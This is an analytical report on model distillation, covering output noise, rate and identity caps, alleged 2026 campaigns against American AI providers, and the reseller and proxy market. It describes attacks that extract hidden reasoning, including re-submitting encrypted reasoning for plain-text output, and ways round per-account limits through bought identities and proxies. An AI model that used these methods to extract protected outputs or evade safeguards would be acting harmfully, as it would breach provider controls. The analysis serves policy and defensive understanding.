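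This bound covers only the recovery of one input's scores. A student trains on many inputs, and the errors partly cancel across them. Even without repeats, Wang and colleagues' students avoided about 40% of the fall in accuracy that the noise had caused in the teacher. The cost of training a good copy therefore has to come from experiments. In the main one, the teacher was an image classifier that kept 75% of its normal accuracy:

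| Queries per image | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student's accuracy | 50.0% | 54.3% | 56.9% | 59.2% | 60.4% |

The student reached 60.5% without noise. Coming close to that with noise therefore took 16 times as many queries, and Wang and colleagues estimate that a merely usable copy takes 4 to 8 times as many.

The provider can block this kind of averaging by making the noise depend only on the input, so that every repeat returns the same scores. Sixteen repeats then left the student at 50.3%. The copier would instead have to find or write near-duplicates of each input, which uses up his data budget as well as his query budget. A provider could do the same with text, returning the same altered answer whenever someone repeats a prompt, but an honest user who asked again would get the same mistake.

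Wang and colleagues also tested a 7-billion-parameter Qwen teacher on 12,042 multiple-choice questions. Training on its normal scores had raised the accuracy of three smaller students by 7.0, 3.1 and 3.6 points. When noise cut the teacher's accuracy from 72.0% to 53.1%, the smallest student still gained 2.3 points, and the other two finished slightly below where they started. Wang and colleagues did not test free text, and few leading models now return the scores that their method protects.

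### What a factor does to a cap

In the experiments where asking again helped, altered answers raised the price of a copy by a factor. If a copier needs *N* ordinary answers and *kN* altered ones, a cap of *C* answers stops him because of the alteration only when

$$N \leq C < kN$$

A query cap below *N* would have stopped the rival anyway, and a cap of *kN* or more still lets him finish. Without a cap, he just takes longer. The next table applies two factors from the experiments to the two amounts of data given earlier, assuming a single account. The factor of 16 is speculative for text because it comes from image classifiers.

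| Job and rate limit | Ordinary answers | Twice as many | 16 times as many |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 mathematics solutions, 10 requests a minute | 1 hour 40 minutes | 3 hours 20 minutes | 27 hours |
| 1.2 million long answers, 400,000 output tokens a minute | 17 days | 35 days | 9 months |

For a narrow skill, neither factor matters at today's rate limits. For broad reasoning, a factor of 16 would delay a copier with only one account, but someone with 16 accounts could cancel the delay.

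The provider can't keep the whole factor if it alters everyone's answers. Honest users who have to ask 1.6 times as often need a cap 1.6 times as high, and the copier gets the same increase. At the higher strengths in Libon and colleagues' test, that increase was enough to undo nearly all the damage to the copy, so the alteration would have made the service worse without making the cap stricter in practice. At milder strengths, a provider might keep a small advantage. To gain much more, it has to alter only the answers it gives to suspected copiers, as Wang and colleagues propose.

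### Changing answers without notice

The US government now recommends something similar. The NSA, CISA and the FBI issued a joint advisory on 8 September 2026, according to WaterISAC's *China-Based AI Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The agencies accuse several Chinese companies of distilling American models and advise providers on how to respond.

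Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* reports advice that depends on how sure the provider is that a customer is distilling its model. If the provider only suspects distillation, it can vary its answers, limit the depth of the reasoning, reach correct conclusions by different routes or make the style inconsistent. It can also send the customer to a weaker model without saying so. Once it has confirmed the distillation, it can alter the answers themselves, again without telling the customer.

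Jiang's results give little reason to expect much from varying the style of answers, since even heavy paraphrasing did not make his student model worse. Sending a suspected user's queries to a weaker model should work better, because a rival can learn less from its answers, but it does the most harm to wrongly suspected customers. The advisory also suggests differential privacy, a way of adding noise that comes with a mathematical guarantee, but notes that this can make a model less accurate. Jiang thinks the noise would be impractically large for generated text.

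Before the advisory appeared, at least one company seems to have altered what its product sends. Libon and colleagues cite Kim's (2026) analysis of leaked source code for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. According to Kim, Anthropic's API silently added descriptions of nonexistent tools to some sessions, presumably so that anyone who recorded those sessions would train a student model on false material. Kim also reports that the API summarized the model's reasoning between steps.

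Keeping the changes to answers secret helps against a copier, who would otherwise switch accounts or start cleaning the data. The secret may not last, since he can look for a defence by repeating queries and comparing the answers. Wang and colleagues argue that a provider can flag accounts more readily when the penalty is a worse answer and not a ban, but that would also mean flagging more innocent customers by mistake. They say that providers should keep such noise out of safety-critical systems and that customers who use the full scores need a way to appeal, but customers can't appeal if they don't know that their answers have changed.

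Altered answers can spoil researchers' results without leaving any sign. An evaluator whose account received Wang and colleagues' noise would have recorded 53% for a model that scores 72% without it. An evaluator testing for dangerous abilities could judge a model safe because the provider had quietly substituted a weaker one. In the painter example, the teacher refuses to help and then solves the problem. Someone studying whether written reasoning reflects how a model reaches its answers might mistake this for a strange fault in the model, when the defence had caused it.

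The advisory says that providers should tell safety researchers and outside evaluators when they change a model's behaviour. Providers can do this only if they know who those people are. The warning is least likely to reach the researchers who most need it, those with ordinary accounts whom the provider has mistaken for people copying the model. In an enclave, the operator knows who every user is and can promise unaltered answers. Those answers would be as useful as before for training a student model, so the operator would have to rely on the cap and on checking what leaves the enclave.

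## What do the alleged distillation campaigns show about volume?

Since January 2025, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and the US government have publicly complained of distillation campaigns, most of which they blame on Chinese companies. The alleged volumes range from 16,000 prompts to more than 151 million exchanges, and the largest far exceed what researchers have needed to train good reasoning models. However, the average per account is roughly a thousand exchanges a day at most, and often fewer than thirty. No accuser has published the logs or training data that would show how much of this material a rival used.

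### The first accusations

OpenAI opened an investigation with Microsoft shortly after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, according to TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. On 12 February 2026, OpenAI sent the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party a memo accusing DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American models through "new, obfuscated methods", including third-party services that masked where requests came from. Just Security reports that OpenAI accused DeepSeek employees of finding ways round its access restrictions. Neither outlet's description of the memo gives a number of exchanges or accounts.

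The next day, Google said it had disrupted a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts intended to make Gemini reveal its reasoning. That figure is less than twice the 59,029 questions that Muennighoff and colleagues put to Gemini for s1, and less than a tenth of the number of answers in OpenThoughts 3.

On 23 February Anthropic accused three companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts between them. It attributed more than 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, and over 13 million to MiniMax. DeepSeek allegedly sought reasoning, grading and politically safe rewordings of sensitive questions, while the other two mainly sought programming and agent work.

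Anthropic's evidence consists of matching IP addresses, request metadata, and signs of shared infrastructure. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their platforms. Anthropic says it traced the DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers and matched Moonshot's metadata to the public profiles of senior staff. It checked the timing of the MiniMax campaign against that company's public product plans. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. The account is fairly detailed for a public accusation, but outsiders can't check it without the metadata.

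In April, a White House memo accused foreign entities "principally based in China" of industrial-scale distillation campaigns using tens of thousands of proxy accounts. *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks* (Uren, 2026) quotes the passage, which gives no new count. The number of accounts is similar to Anthropic's figure, so the memo may be repeating the company's claim rather than confirming it.

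### The larger numbers of summer 2026

In June Anthropic wrote to US lawmakers about Alibaba. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) reports that the alleged campaign involved 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, through more than 25,000 fraudulent accounts.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, raised the figure for Alibaba to more than 151 million exchanges between May and July. It also gave volumes for Moonshot, DeepSeek, Zhipu (Z.ai) and Xiaomi. The total for all five companies is about 190 million exchanges, more than eleven times the February total. Most of these campaigns sought the reasoning that Claude normally withholds. Moonshot and DeepSeek also allegedly passed their customers' requests to Claude and returned its answers as if their own models had written them.

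In their joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (8 September 2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI allege that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai have taken "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges" from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. The advisory goes further than the U.S. companies had by calling distillation the core of these developers' work rather than a supplement to it.

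OpenAI published its first detailed count on 30 September in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, which describes an effort to extract its models' hidden reasoning that began in the first week of July. According to Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals 'novel' encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, the users copied encrypted reasoning from one conversation into another and asked the model to write it out in plain text. OpenAI saw 16,000 such prompts from 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July. By 28 July, when it says it fully stopped the operation, it had counted 15,000 suspicious users. It linked a "core cluster" to people working for Moonshot but said it was unclear whether all the activity was related. Johnson notes that OpenAI offered no technical evidence for the link and told him it was withholding further information "for security reasons".

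In October *The Information*, citing unnamed people with direct knowledge, reported that DeepSeek and Moonshot had relied heavily on outputs from OpenAI's flagship, GPT-6 Astra, to train DeepSeek's upgraded V4.1-Flash and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* relays the report, which gives no figure for the volume of outputs, and calls it unverified. Anthropic's tighter defences had reportedly pushed the two companies towards OpenAI.

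On 20 November, OpenAI said it takes action against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* reports that the pace rose considerably over the summer. OpenAI attributes some of the distillation attempts to DeepSeek and to people linked to Moonshot, according to OKDiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos*.

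The table lists the cases that have at least one number.

| Accuser | Accused | Period | Exchanges or prompts | Accounts | Main target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, February 2026 | No company named | Not given | Over 100,000 | Not given | Reasoning |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | DeepSeek | Not given | Over 150,000 | Part of about 24,000 | Reasoning, grading |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Moonshot | Not given | Over 3.4 million | "Hundreds" | Agent work, programming, vision |
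| Anthropic, February 2026 | MiniMax | Not given | Over 13 million | Part of about 24,000 | Agent work, programming |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | Alibaba | 22 April to 5 June | 28.8 million | Over 25,000 | Not given |
| Anthropic, September 2026 | Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | Nearly 5,000 in one of two pools | Reasoning, agent work, programming |
| Anthropic, September 2026 | Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 5,380 in one ten-day period | Reasoning |
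| Anthropic, September 2026 | DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | Not given | Reasoning |
| Anthropic, September 2026 | Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 273 in ten days | Reasoning, grading |
| Anthropic, September 2026 | Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 | Coding sessions |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | People linked to Moonshot, for part of it | 24 and 25 July | 16,000 | 4,000 | Reasoning |

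Anthropic's two figures for Alibaba cover overlapping periods, but the later figure is about five times the earlier one. Even if all 28.8 million exchanges in the June letter fell within the later period, that leaves more than 122 million for the 56 days from 6 June to 31 July, or about 2.2 million a day, compared with 640,000 a day before. Either the campaign more than tripled its pace, or Anthropic later identified traffic that it had not linked to Alibaba in June. The faster pace is possible, since Anthropic reports a peak of nearly 3 million exchanges a day. In that case, most of the copying happened after Anthropic had measured the campaign and begun to write to Congress about it.

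### Exchanges per account

Sixteen million exchanges across 24,000 accounts is an average of about 667 per account. The next table gives the same average wherever an accuser reports both numbers. These averages are approximate because most of the reported figures are qualified with "over", "nearly" or "almost".

| Case | Exchanges | Accounts | Per account | Per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
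| Anthropic's three campaigns, February | 16 million | 24,000 | 667 | Period unknown |
| Alibaba, 45 days | 28.8 million | 25,000 | 1,152 | 26 |
| Alibaba, busiest day | 3 million | 3,500 | 857 | 857 |
| Moonshot, customer requests over ten days | 300,000 | 5,380 | 56 | 6 |
| Zhipu, ten days | 3 million | 273 | 11,000 | 1,100 |
| Xiaomi, 20 days | 400,000 | 1,500 | 267 | 13 |
| OpenAI's case, two days | 16,000 | 4,000 | 4 | 2 |

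The average in the Zhipu row is correct only if the 273 accounts carried all the traffic Anthropic attributed to the company in those ten days. If they carried only the 770,609 exchanges that Anthropic counted in one part of the operation, the average falls to about 2,800 per account, or 280 a day.

Very different campaigns can have the same average of 667 exchanges per account. Suppose 1,000 accounts sent 15,000 exchanges each and the other 23,000 sent about 43 each, for the same total of 16 million. A cap of 1,000 exchanges per account would have cut that total to about 2 million. If every account had sent 667, the same cap would have blocked none of them. Anthropic has not published the distribution across accounts, so nobody outside the company can say what a given cap would have done.

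The February accounts seem to have been used unevenly. Moonshot made 3.4 million exchanges through "hundreds" of accounts, which is about 17,000 per account if it had two hundred and about 3,400 if it had nearly a thousand. That leaves at least 23,000 accounts for DeepSeek and MiniMax, with an average of about 570 exchanges each. Even within one company's share, a few accounts may have made most of the exchanges.

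The average also doesn't show how quickly the accounts were used. Anthropic gives no dates for the February campaigns, so 667 exchanges could be one day's use or six months'. The 24,000 accounts may not all have existed at the same time, since operators replace accounts that a provider bans, and the average counts an account that lasted two hours the same as one that lasted all winter. Daily averages don't show bursts either. 857 exchanges spread evenly over a day is one every 100 seconds, but the same number sent within an hour would exceed a limit of ten a minute.

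An account also doesn't necessarily correspond to one user, since one operator can control thousands of accounts and a reseller can serve many customers through a single account. In February Anthropic described a network of more than 20,000 accounts that mixed distillation with unrelated customers' requests. If some of those accounts mostly served the unrelated customers, dividing the distillation traffic by the total number of accounts gives too low an average for the accounts that did the copying.

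### Sent, kept and trained on

These volumes count the queries that reached the teacher model. The number of useful training examples must be lower, for several reasons given in Anthropic's account.

Some requests were experiments. One company sent more than 12,000, each testing a different way to extract Claude's reasoning, and Claude refused the vast majority. The company then used the few methods that had worked in a larger campaign. OpenAI's prompts need not all have succeeded either. In an internal test reported in OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, automated attackers trying to recover reasoning from an earlier prompt succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards. (That model came out after the July campaign, so the rate is only a hint of what those users achieved.)

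Other requests processed material the copier already had. Zhipu sent captured reasoning back to Claude to clean it up, and Anthropic says that most of the 3 million exchanges over ten days were for this cleanup. One finished example could therefore take two or more exchanges. Zhipu also had Claude filter training data and grade other models' answers, including those of a competing American model. Alibaba used Claude to help build its training systems. This work may well have improved the companies' models, but it doesn't produce one training example per exchange.

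Moonshot redirected almost 300,000 of its users' requests to Claude in ten days, and Anthropic says that Moonshot saved "at least a portion" of the exchanges. The rest may have only let Moonshot sell Claude's answers as Kimi's, which would be a serious deception but not distillation.

The counts can also be too low, because Anthropic can count only the traffic it detects and attributes. SenseTime, another Chinese company it accuses, bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude, so it could add to its training set without querying Claude itself. MiniMax allegedly ran a reseller service through a shell company to collect such conversations. Anthropic gives no volume for either in September.

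How many examples a company needs depends on what it is copying. DeepSeek's alleged 150,000 exchanges before February are less than a fifth of the roughly 800,000 examples it used to train its smaller R1 models. Its alleged 12.1 million exchanges in July averaged about 864,000 a day, enough to match the size of OpenThoughts 3 in a day and a half. At the rate of its busiest day, Alibaba would have matched it in under ten hours. These are very large amounts for copying reasoning in mathematics, science and programming.

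The volumes look less excessive for agent work, which most of the accused companies wanted. At 50 exchanges per task, as in the earlier illustration, MiniMax's 13 million exchanges would cover 260,000 tasks, and DeepSeek's 150,000 would cover only 3,000. The copier would also discard the tasks that failed. Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would still cover about 3 million tasks, so its campaign was large even by this measure.

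Anthropic says its own research found significant gains from distillation with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. It gives no figures, but the claim fits the published experiments. The claim also suggests that much of the volume was more than was needed, or served other purposes. If so, halving the number of exchanges in a campaign might hardly affect the distilled model.

The value of each exchange also varies. OpenAI trained two copies of one student model on a teacher model's programming and defensive security work, one with the exact reasoning and the other with the summaries that users normally get. OKDiario reports that the copy trained on exact reasoning usually did better after fine-tuning, but that after further training it stayed ahead only with the largest amount of computing tested. With less, the copy trained on summaries did better. Sixteen thousand prompts that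 expose hidden reasoning may therefore be more useful to a copier than the same number of ordinary prompts, though perhaps not by much once training is finished.

### Dates that don't fit

The advisory makes the most specific claims about which outputs went into which model, and some of them can't be right as written. It says DeepSeek used twelve American models "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train R1 and V3, but three of the twelve were released after that period. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 came out in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out at the end of September.

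The problem is worse for V3 and R1, the models that made DeepSeek famous, which it released in December 2024 and January 2025. At least eight of the twelve listed models came out later, beginning with Claude 3.7 in February 2025, so they can't have contributed to either. That leaves mainly GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The list also includes "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano", but OpenAI released nothing under exactly those names.

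On a charitable reading, the agencies meant the whole R1 and V3 families. DeepSeek updated both during 2025 and released V3.1 in August, so the later models on the list could have helped with those versions. In that case the end date is wrong by several months, but the underlying intelligence may be sound. But the agencies also use the campaign to argue that DeepSeek's well-known training cost of $5.6 million is misleading. That figure is for the original V3, and most of the listed models came out too late to influence that model.

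Moonshot's list includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI published in August 2025 for anyone to download. Distilling it requires no OpenAI account and evades no limit, so it doesn't belong among restricted capabilities extracted from an API. The list also counts one Google image model twice, as Gemini 2.5 Flash-Image and under its nickname, Nano Banana. The agencies say that Gemini 3 Pro helped to improve MiniMax's M2. But MiniMax released M2 in October 2025, a month before Google released Gemini 3 Pro, so only a later version could have benefited.

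The advisory also conflicts somewhat with Anthropic's account. According to the advisory, Moonshot took significant data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic's September report says that only one distillation case involved Fable or the related Mythos models. In that report, Zhipu tried to copy Fable's cybersecurity skills and gave up, while Moonshot targeted Opus, an older line of models.

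The campaigns may still have happened. An analyst could have made all these mistakes by merging several lists of intercepted model names without checking dates. But the mistakes make the advisory poor evidence for its strongest claim, that distillation is the core of these companies' development, because that claim depends on knowing which outputs trained which models.

### Denials and doubts

China's embassy in Washington called the White House's accusations "pure slander", Uren reported in May. Moonshot has denied using distillation to develop its models, according to IBTimes UK. Alibaba did not answer questions from the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, after the June letter. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, instead quoted Tian Feng, a former head of a SenseTime research institute, who called distillation a common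 industry technique and accused Anthropic of trying to hold China back. Anthropic has since accused SenseTime as well. Neither Tian's argument nor the embassy's statement addresses the alleged accounts or volumes.

A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai describes the White House memo as an attempt to keep access to frontier AI, and competition over it, in line with American interests. The accusers do have interests at stake. Anthropic sells the model it says others copied, and it has long campaigned for tighter controls on chip sales to China. VentureBeat's *Anthropic says DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax used 24,000 fake accounts* notes that the company explicitly tied its February accusation to that campaign. These interests are a reason to want to see the logs, but they don't justify assuming that the numbers are false.

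Chinese officials have been less dismissive in private. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters report from November, describes meetings in Chengdu in July at which American officials raised the issue. The Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting where it amounted to intellectual property theft, but made no concrete commitment.

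Reuters also reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, which are better evidence of training than any of the accusations because the developers describe it themselves. In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University reported choosing about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, having GPT-4o mini translate them, and using the resulting 10,750 bilingual examples to train a 72-billion-weight Qwen model. In April 2025, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to generate material for smaller Qwen models. These papers show that Chinese developers have trained models on American outputs, but not that they covertly collected millions of exchanges. The only volume Reuters gives is far smaller.

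An American official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disagreed, saying it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

Lambert took a similar view in February. According to a reader's summary in the comments on Interconnects, he thought that distillation's effect on Chinese companies was real but mixed, that DeepSeek's use was negligible, and that restricting chips would matter more than policing APIs. The figure of 150,000 exchanges supports him on DeepSeek, at least for a general-purpose model. It can't settle the question for 2026, because DeepSeek's alleged volume in two weeks of July was 80 times as large. Lambert's later post *How distillation is used today* adds that the best open models are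 now strong enough to serve as teachers, which removes the need to query Claude or GPT.

Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* argues that not every Chinese company needs distillation. It predicts that permanently losing access to it would set some companies back temporarily, and independent developers more than large technology companies with rich data of their own. The prediction is untested, but it is consistent with the training experiments, in which the same answers produced very different results depending on the student model. A company that gains a lot from a million of Claude's answers must already have built a capable model.

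Properly measuring how much the collected answers contributed would require training the same model with and without them. Only the accused companies could do that, and they have no reason to publish the result. Comparing the finished models is a poor substitute because, as IBTimes UK notes, similar outputs alone don't prove that one company trained on another's.

### Did the limits hold?

If the reported volumes are even roughly right, usage limits did not prevent large-scale collection. Anthropic and OpenAI say they disrupted the campaigns with classifiers, investigations, technical fixes and bans, and neither says that a copier ran out of quota.

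This is unsurprising given the averages. A limit of ten requests a minute would allow about 17 times the average for Alibaba's accounts on its busiest day and 13 times the higher estimate for Zhipu's. Some accounts must have used far more than the average, since the advisory tells providers to look for new accounts that immediately use the maximum. Limits did cap how much each of those accounts could send, and the pattern gave the provider a clue. Anthropic also thought that DeepSeek was spreading its requests over several accounts partly to increase throughput, which makes sense only if the limit on a single account was restricting it.

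Rate limits alone can't explain why Alibaba used more than 3,500 accounts, however. If its 3 million daily exchanges each returned 2,000 tokens, it collected 6 billion tokens a day. At the lowest standard limit for Claude Opus 5.5, one account can collect 576 million tokens a day, so about eleven accounts would have been enough, though limits on the older models Alibaba targeted may have been lower. Monthly spending caps, smaller quotas on consumer subscriptions and the expectation that accounts would be banned are more likely reasons for the rest.

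A much lower cap on each account's total use would not have changed the outcome for a copier with 24,000 accounts, who needs only 50 exchanges from each to collect 1.2 million answers. A cap of 100 per account, which an ordinary customer could reach in a day, would still allow 2.4 million. In OpenAI's case, users averaged four prompts each over two days, and a limit below that would make the service unusable.

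All these cases involve copiers with the money and contacts to obtain accounts in bulk, and providers noticed them partly because they were so large. Limits may have discouraged people with one or two accounts who wanted a million answers, but there is no record of campaigns that never started. The record also leaves out anyone who collected only a thousand mathematics solutions, since that would look like an afternoon's ordinary use.

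## How do multiple accounts, resellers and pooling defeat limits set per person?

A limit on each person's use restricts the total only if a copier can't pass for several people. Suppose a provider allows *C* exchanges per identity and the copier controls *n* identities. He can collect

$$T = C \times n$$

The provider sets the cap per identity, *C*, but the copier can offset any cut by raising the number of identities, *n*. If each identity costs him *p*, collecting *T* exchanges takes *T*/*C* identities and costs *pT*/*C*, which adds *p*/*C* to the price of each exchange. A strict cap with cheap identities can therefore protect a model less than a generous cap with expensive ones. Computer scientists call posing as many users a Sybil attack, and it is a problem for anything rationed by user, such as online polls and free trials.

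### The price of an extra identity

Francis Cheng, a Hong Kong technology journalist, investigated the trade in Claude accounts for the newsletter ChinaTalk in December 2026. He found an online shop that charged a one-off $20 to get an account through Anthropic's identity check. A site that tracks such prices listed offers from 65 yuan, about $10.

Suppose a copier wants 1.2 million long answers, as many as OpenThoughts 3 contains, and pays $20 per identity. The fourth column shows the cost if each identity cost ten times as much.

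| Cap per identity | Identities needed | Cost at $20 each | Cost at $200 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 answers | 12,000 | $240,000 | $2.4 million |
| 1,000 answers | 1,200 | $24,000 | $240,000 |
| 10,000 answers | 120 | $2,400 | $24,000 |

The answers contain about 10 billion tokens, which would cost $200,000 at an assumed $20 per million. At $20 per identity, a cap of 1,000 adds 12% to that bill. A cap of 100 more than doubles the bill, but is too low for many ordinary customers. Someone who wants only 1,000 mathematics solutions could get around the cap of 100 with ten identities, for $200.

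The real cost could be higher, because many accounts don't last long enough to use up their allowance. If the provider bans half of them before they return any answers, the copier needs twice as many. One seller warned buyers that Anthropic might ban an account immediately after it passed the identity check, and offered no refund. The copier also has to pay for access as well as verification. The shop that charged $20 for verification rented out accounts for $80 or $180 a month, depending on the plan.

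It is also unclear whether anyone could supply 12,000 verified identities at that price. One broker told Cheng that he charges less per account for bulk orders, but recruiters must eventually run short of willing people. The documented trade is small. In November an Indonesian publication counted 28 listings from 16 sellers offering help with Claude's identity checks. A student who recruited for the brokers estimated that she had brought in about 20 people.

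Those recruits earned far less than the shops charged. One Indonesian woman received about $1 for opening an account and buying a subscription. In the student's case, each completed job paid about $3. She kept a little over $1 and the recruit got the rest. Neither knew who would use the accounts. The gap between wages and shop prices is so large that competition could push prices down.

Some of the brokers had already arranged identity checks for customers of cryptocurrency exchanges, and one said that mostly the same people overseas did the work for Claude. In 2019 an investor in Beijing paid about $90 for someone else's identity documents. By 2024, recruiters offered Indonesians less than $2 to verify an account at an exchange. Cheng puts the difference at about 98%, but he compares what a buyer paid with what a recruit earned, so the price to buyers may have fallen much less.

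### How the market supplies access

Most buyers use a reseller proxy instead of assembling accounts themselves. The proxy forwards their requests through accounts it controls, so the provider sees the proxy, not the customer. The Chinese name for such a service translates as "transfer station". *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* (Qian, 2026) describes a supply chain in which some people supply accounts, others run the proxies, and others resell access to individual customers. Hardly anyone runs the whole chain. If a provider bans one operator's accounts, the suppliers and customers remain, and Qian says a replacement can be running within hours.

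She argues that Anthropic and the White House misread this market when they presented proxies as a tool that a few Chinese AI companies had designed for distillation. In her account, professors, students, programmers and hobbyists all use them. A company that wants to distill Claude can evade limits by becoming another customer, which is easier than building its own network.

Resellers advertise openly and take payment in yuan, according to *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* (Dagher, Xiao and Feldman, 2026). The Information's *How China's Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market* quotes an occupant of a Beijing office building who says six of its roughly 30 tenants sell access to American models.

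Qian puts resellers' usual price at 70 to 90% below the official one. Shared subscriptions explain part of the discount. Claude's Max plan costs a flat $200, but its full allowance would cost far more through the pay-per-token API. A reseller can therefore divide one plan among several customers and charge each of them less than the API price.

Access also comes from free trial credit, stolen cards and stolen API keys. Simon Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI on his blog, summarizes an investigation by Matt Lenhard that identifies companies' poorly protected customer-service bots as another source. A copier who uses a stolen key or someone else's bot uses up another customer's allowance, and gets higher limits if that customer is a large business.

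At these discounts, the $200,000 worth of answers in the example would cost between $20,000 and $60,000. A copier could then pay less to evade the limits than to obey them. The formula doesn't allow for this because it treats each identity as an added cost.

A copier who buys access through a proxy may not get the model he pays for, though, because the proxy can send his requests to a cheaper model and label the answers as Claude's. Qian cites researchers at the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security in Germany, who audited 17 proxies. Access sold as "Gemini-2.5" scored 37.0% on a medical test, while Google's own API scored 83.8%. A copier who trains a student model on such answers might be copying a model he could have downloaded for free. A careful copier would test a proxy before buying a million answers from it, but the operator could switch models after the test.

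### What the counts measure

In the largest account network on record, which Anthropic described in February 2026, a single proxy operator ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. Anthropic didn't start asking selected users for photo identification and a live selfie until April, so the network's size doesn't show how many verified accounts an operator could obtain now.

Two other figures that appeared in September are counts of relays, the servers that receive customers' requests and forward them. *80,000 relay servers help users in China slip past U.S. AI region bans* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the security company Team Cymru confirmed 10,867 relays during eight days of scanning, and that its total later passed 80,000. A relay may draw on one account or thousands, so neither figure gives the number of accounts, users or copiers. The increase also doesn't show that the market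 grew sevenfold, since longer scanning finds more servers and may count a server again if its address changes.

Team Cymru found the first 10,867 relays on 457 networks, none of which hosted more than about 11% of them. More than 4,000 addresses in China and Hong Kong connected to one group of 304 relays in the United States over eight days. That is about 13 addresses per relay if each address used only one relay, so many of these services are probably small.

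Seventeen relays sent traffic directly to Anthropic's API, uploading about 81 gigabytes and downloading about 1.4. Markovic notes that this could fit large-scale automated querying, but Team Cymru couldn't read the prompts or answers and so couldn't confirm distillation. The 58-to-1 ratio of uploads to downloads fits ordinary programming agents at least as well, because an agent resends the whole history of its task at each step. Someone collecting worked mathematics solutions would send short questions and receive long answers. The download volume is also modest. As plain text at four bytes per token, 1.4 gigabytes would hold 350 million tokens, about 3% of the size of OpenThoughts 3, though compression and formatting make this a rough comparison.

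Russia has a similar market. UA.News' *Russian businesses are spending millions on underground access to ChatGPT and Claude* (2026), citing the Russian newspaper Vedomosti, reports that the number of unofficial sellers there grew from almost none at the end of 2025 to about 50 by August 2026. GPTunneL, a Russian company that resells AI services, estimates their turnover at 100 to 150 million roubles a month, compared with about 700 million for legal sellers. GPTunneL presumably competes with the unofficial sellers, and nobody seems to have checked its estimate. Some requests reportedly pass through three or four intermediaries, including Chinese proxies, so the same account pool may serve customers in both countries.

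### One account, many people

Proxies also mean that an account no longer corresponds to one person. Suppose a copier sends 100,000 requests a day through 20,000 accounts, and other customers send 50 a day through each of the same accounts. Each account sends 55 requests a day, only five of them for the copier. A daily limit of 60 per account would block none of these requests, while a limit of 50 would block five from each account, most of which would probably belong to other people.

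Anthropic's September report describes a real account of this kind, although the case concerned virus research, not distillation. What looked like one customer was a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated clients, who together exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. MITRE's *AI Service Proxies*, an entry in a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, cites mixed traffic as a reason abuse through these services is hard to detect.

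Rival copiers can share accounts too. When Anthropic banned one pool that Alibaba had allegedly used, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool, where some accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Anthropic could not work out how much each company had collected just by counting the exchanges on a shared account.

Heavy use through a proxy isn't always distillation. In another case from the report, a Chinese company ran a network of dating apps on Claude and sent about 2.36 million messages in two weeks, using reseller proxies and "throwaway organizations" (organization accounts created for temporary use). This was deceptive but wasn't distillation, because the messages went to people who thought they were dating someone and weren't used to train a model.

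Limits can also lead customers who aren't copying a model to use extra accounts. Cheng interviewed the founder of an AI image company who usually needs the allowance of six or seven Claude Max accounts for his own work and estimates that he has lost nearly 20 accounts to bans. To a provider that only counted accounts, he would look like a small copying operation.

### Buying conversations instead of asking questions

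A proxy operator handles every prompt and answer and can keep a copy. If he sells those records, the buyer gets training data without sending the provider any requests, so no limit on the buyer's own use can affect him. The proxy's customers generate the records while using the model for their own purposes, so a cap would reduce the number of records only by stopping customers from doing their work.

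For agent work, such records may be more useful than answers to invented prompts, because they can contain real programs, test results and the corrections users asked for. A copier also needs working environments where a student model can practise, and Anthropic says that Xiaomi used Claude to reconstruct developers' environments from recorded conversations. But the buyer can't choose the questions, and the provider may have hidden the reasoning. Extracting that reasoning from a saved conversation takes further requests to the provider, which a limit could count.

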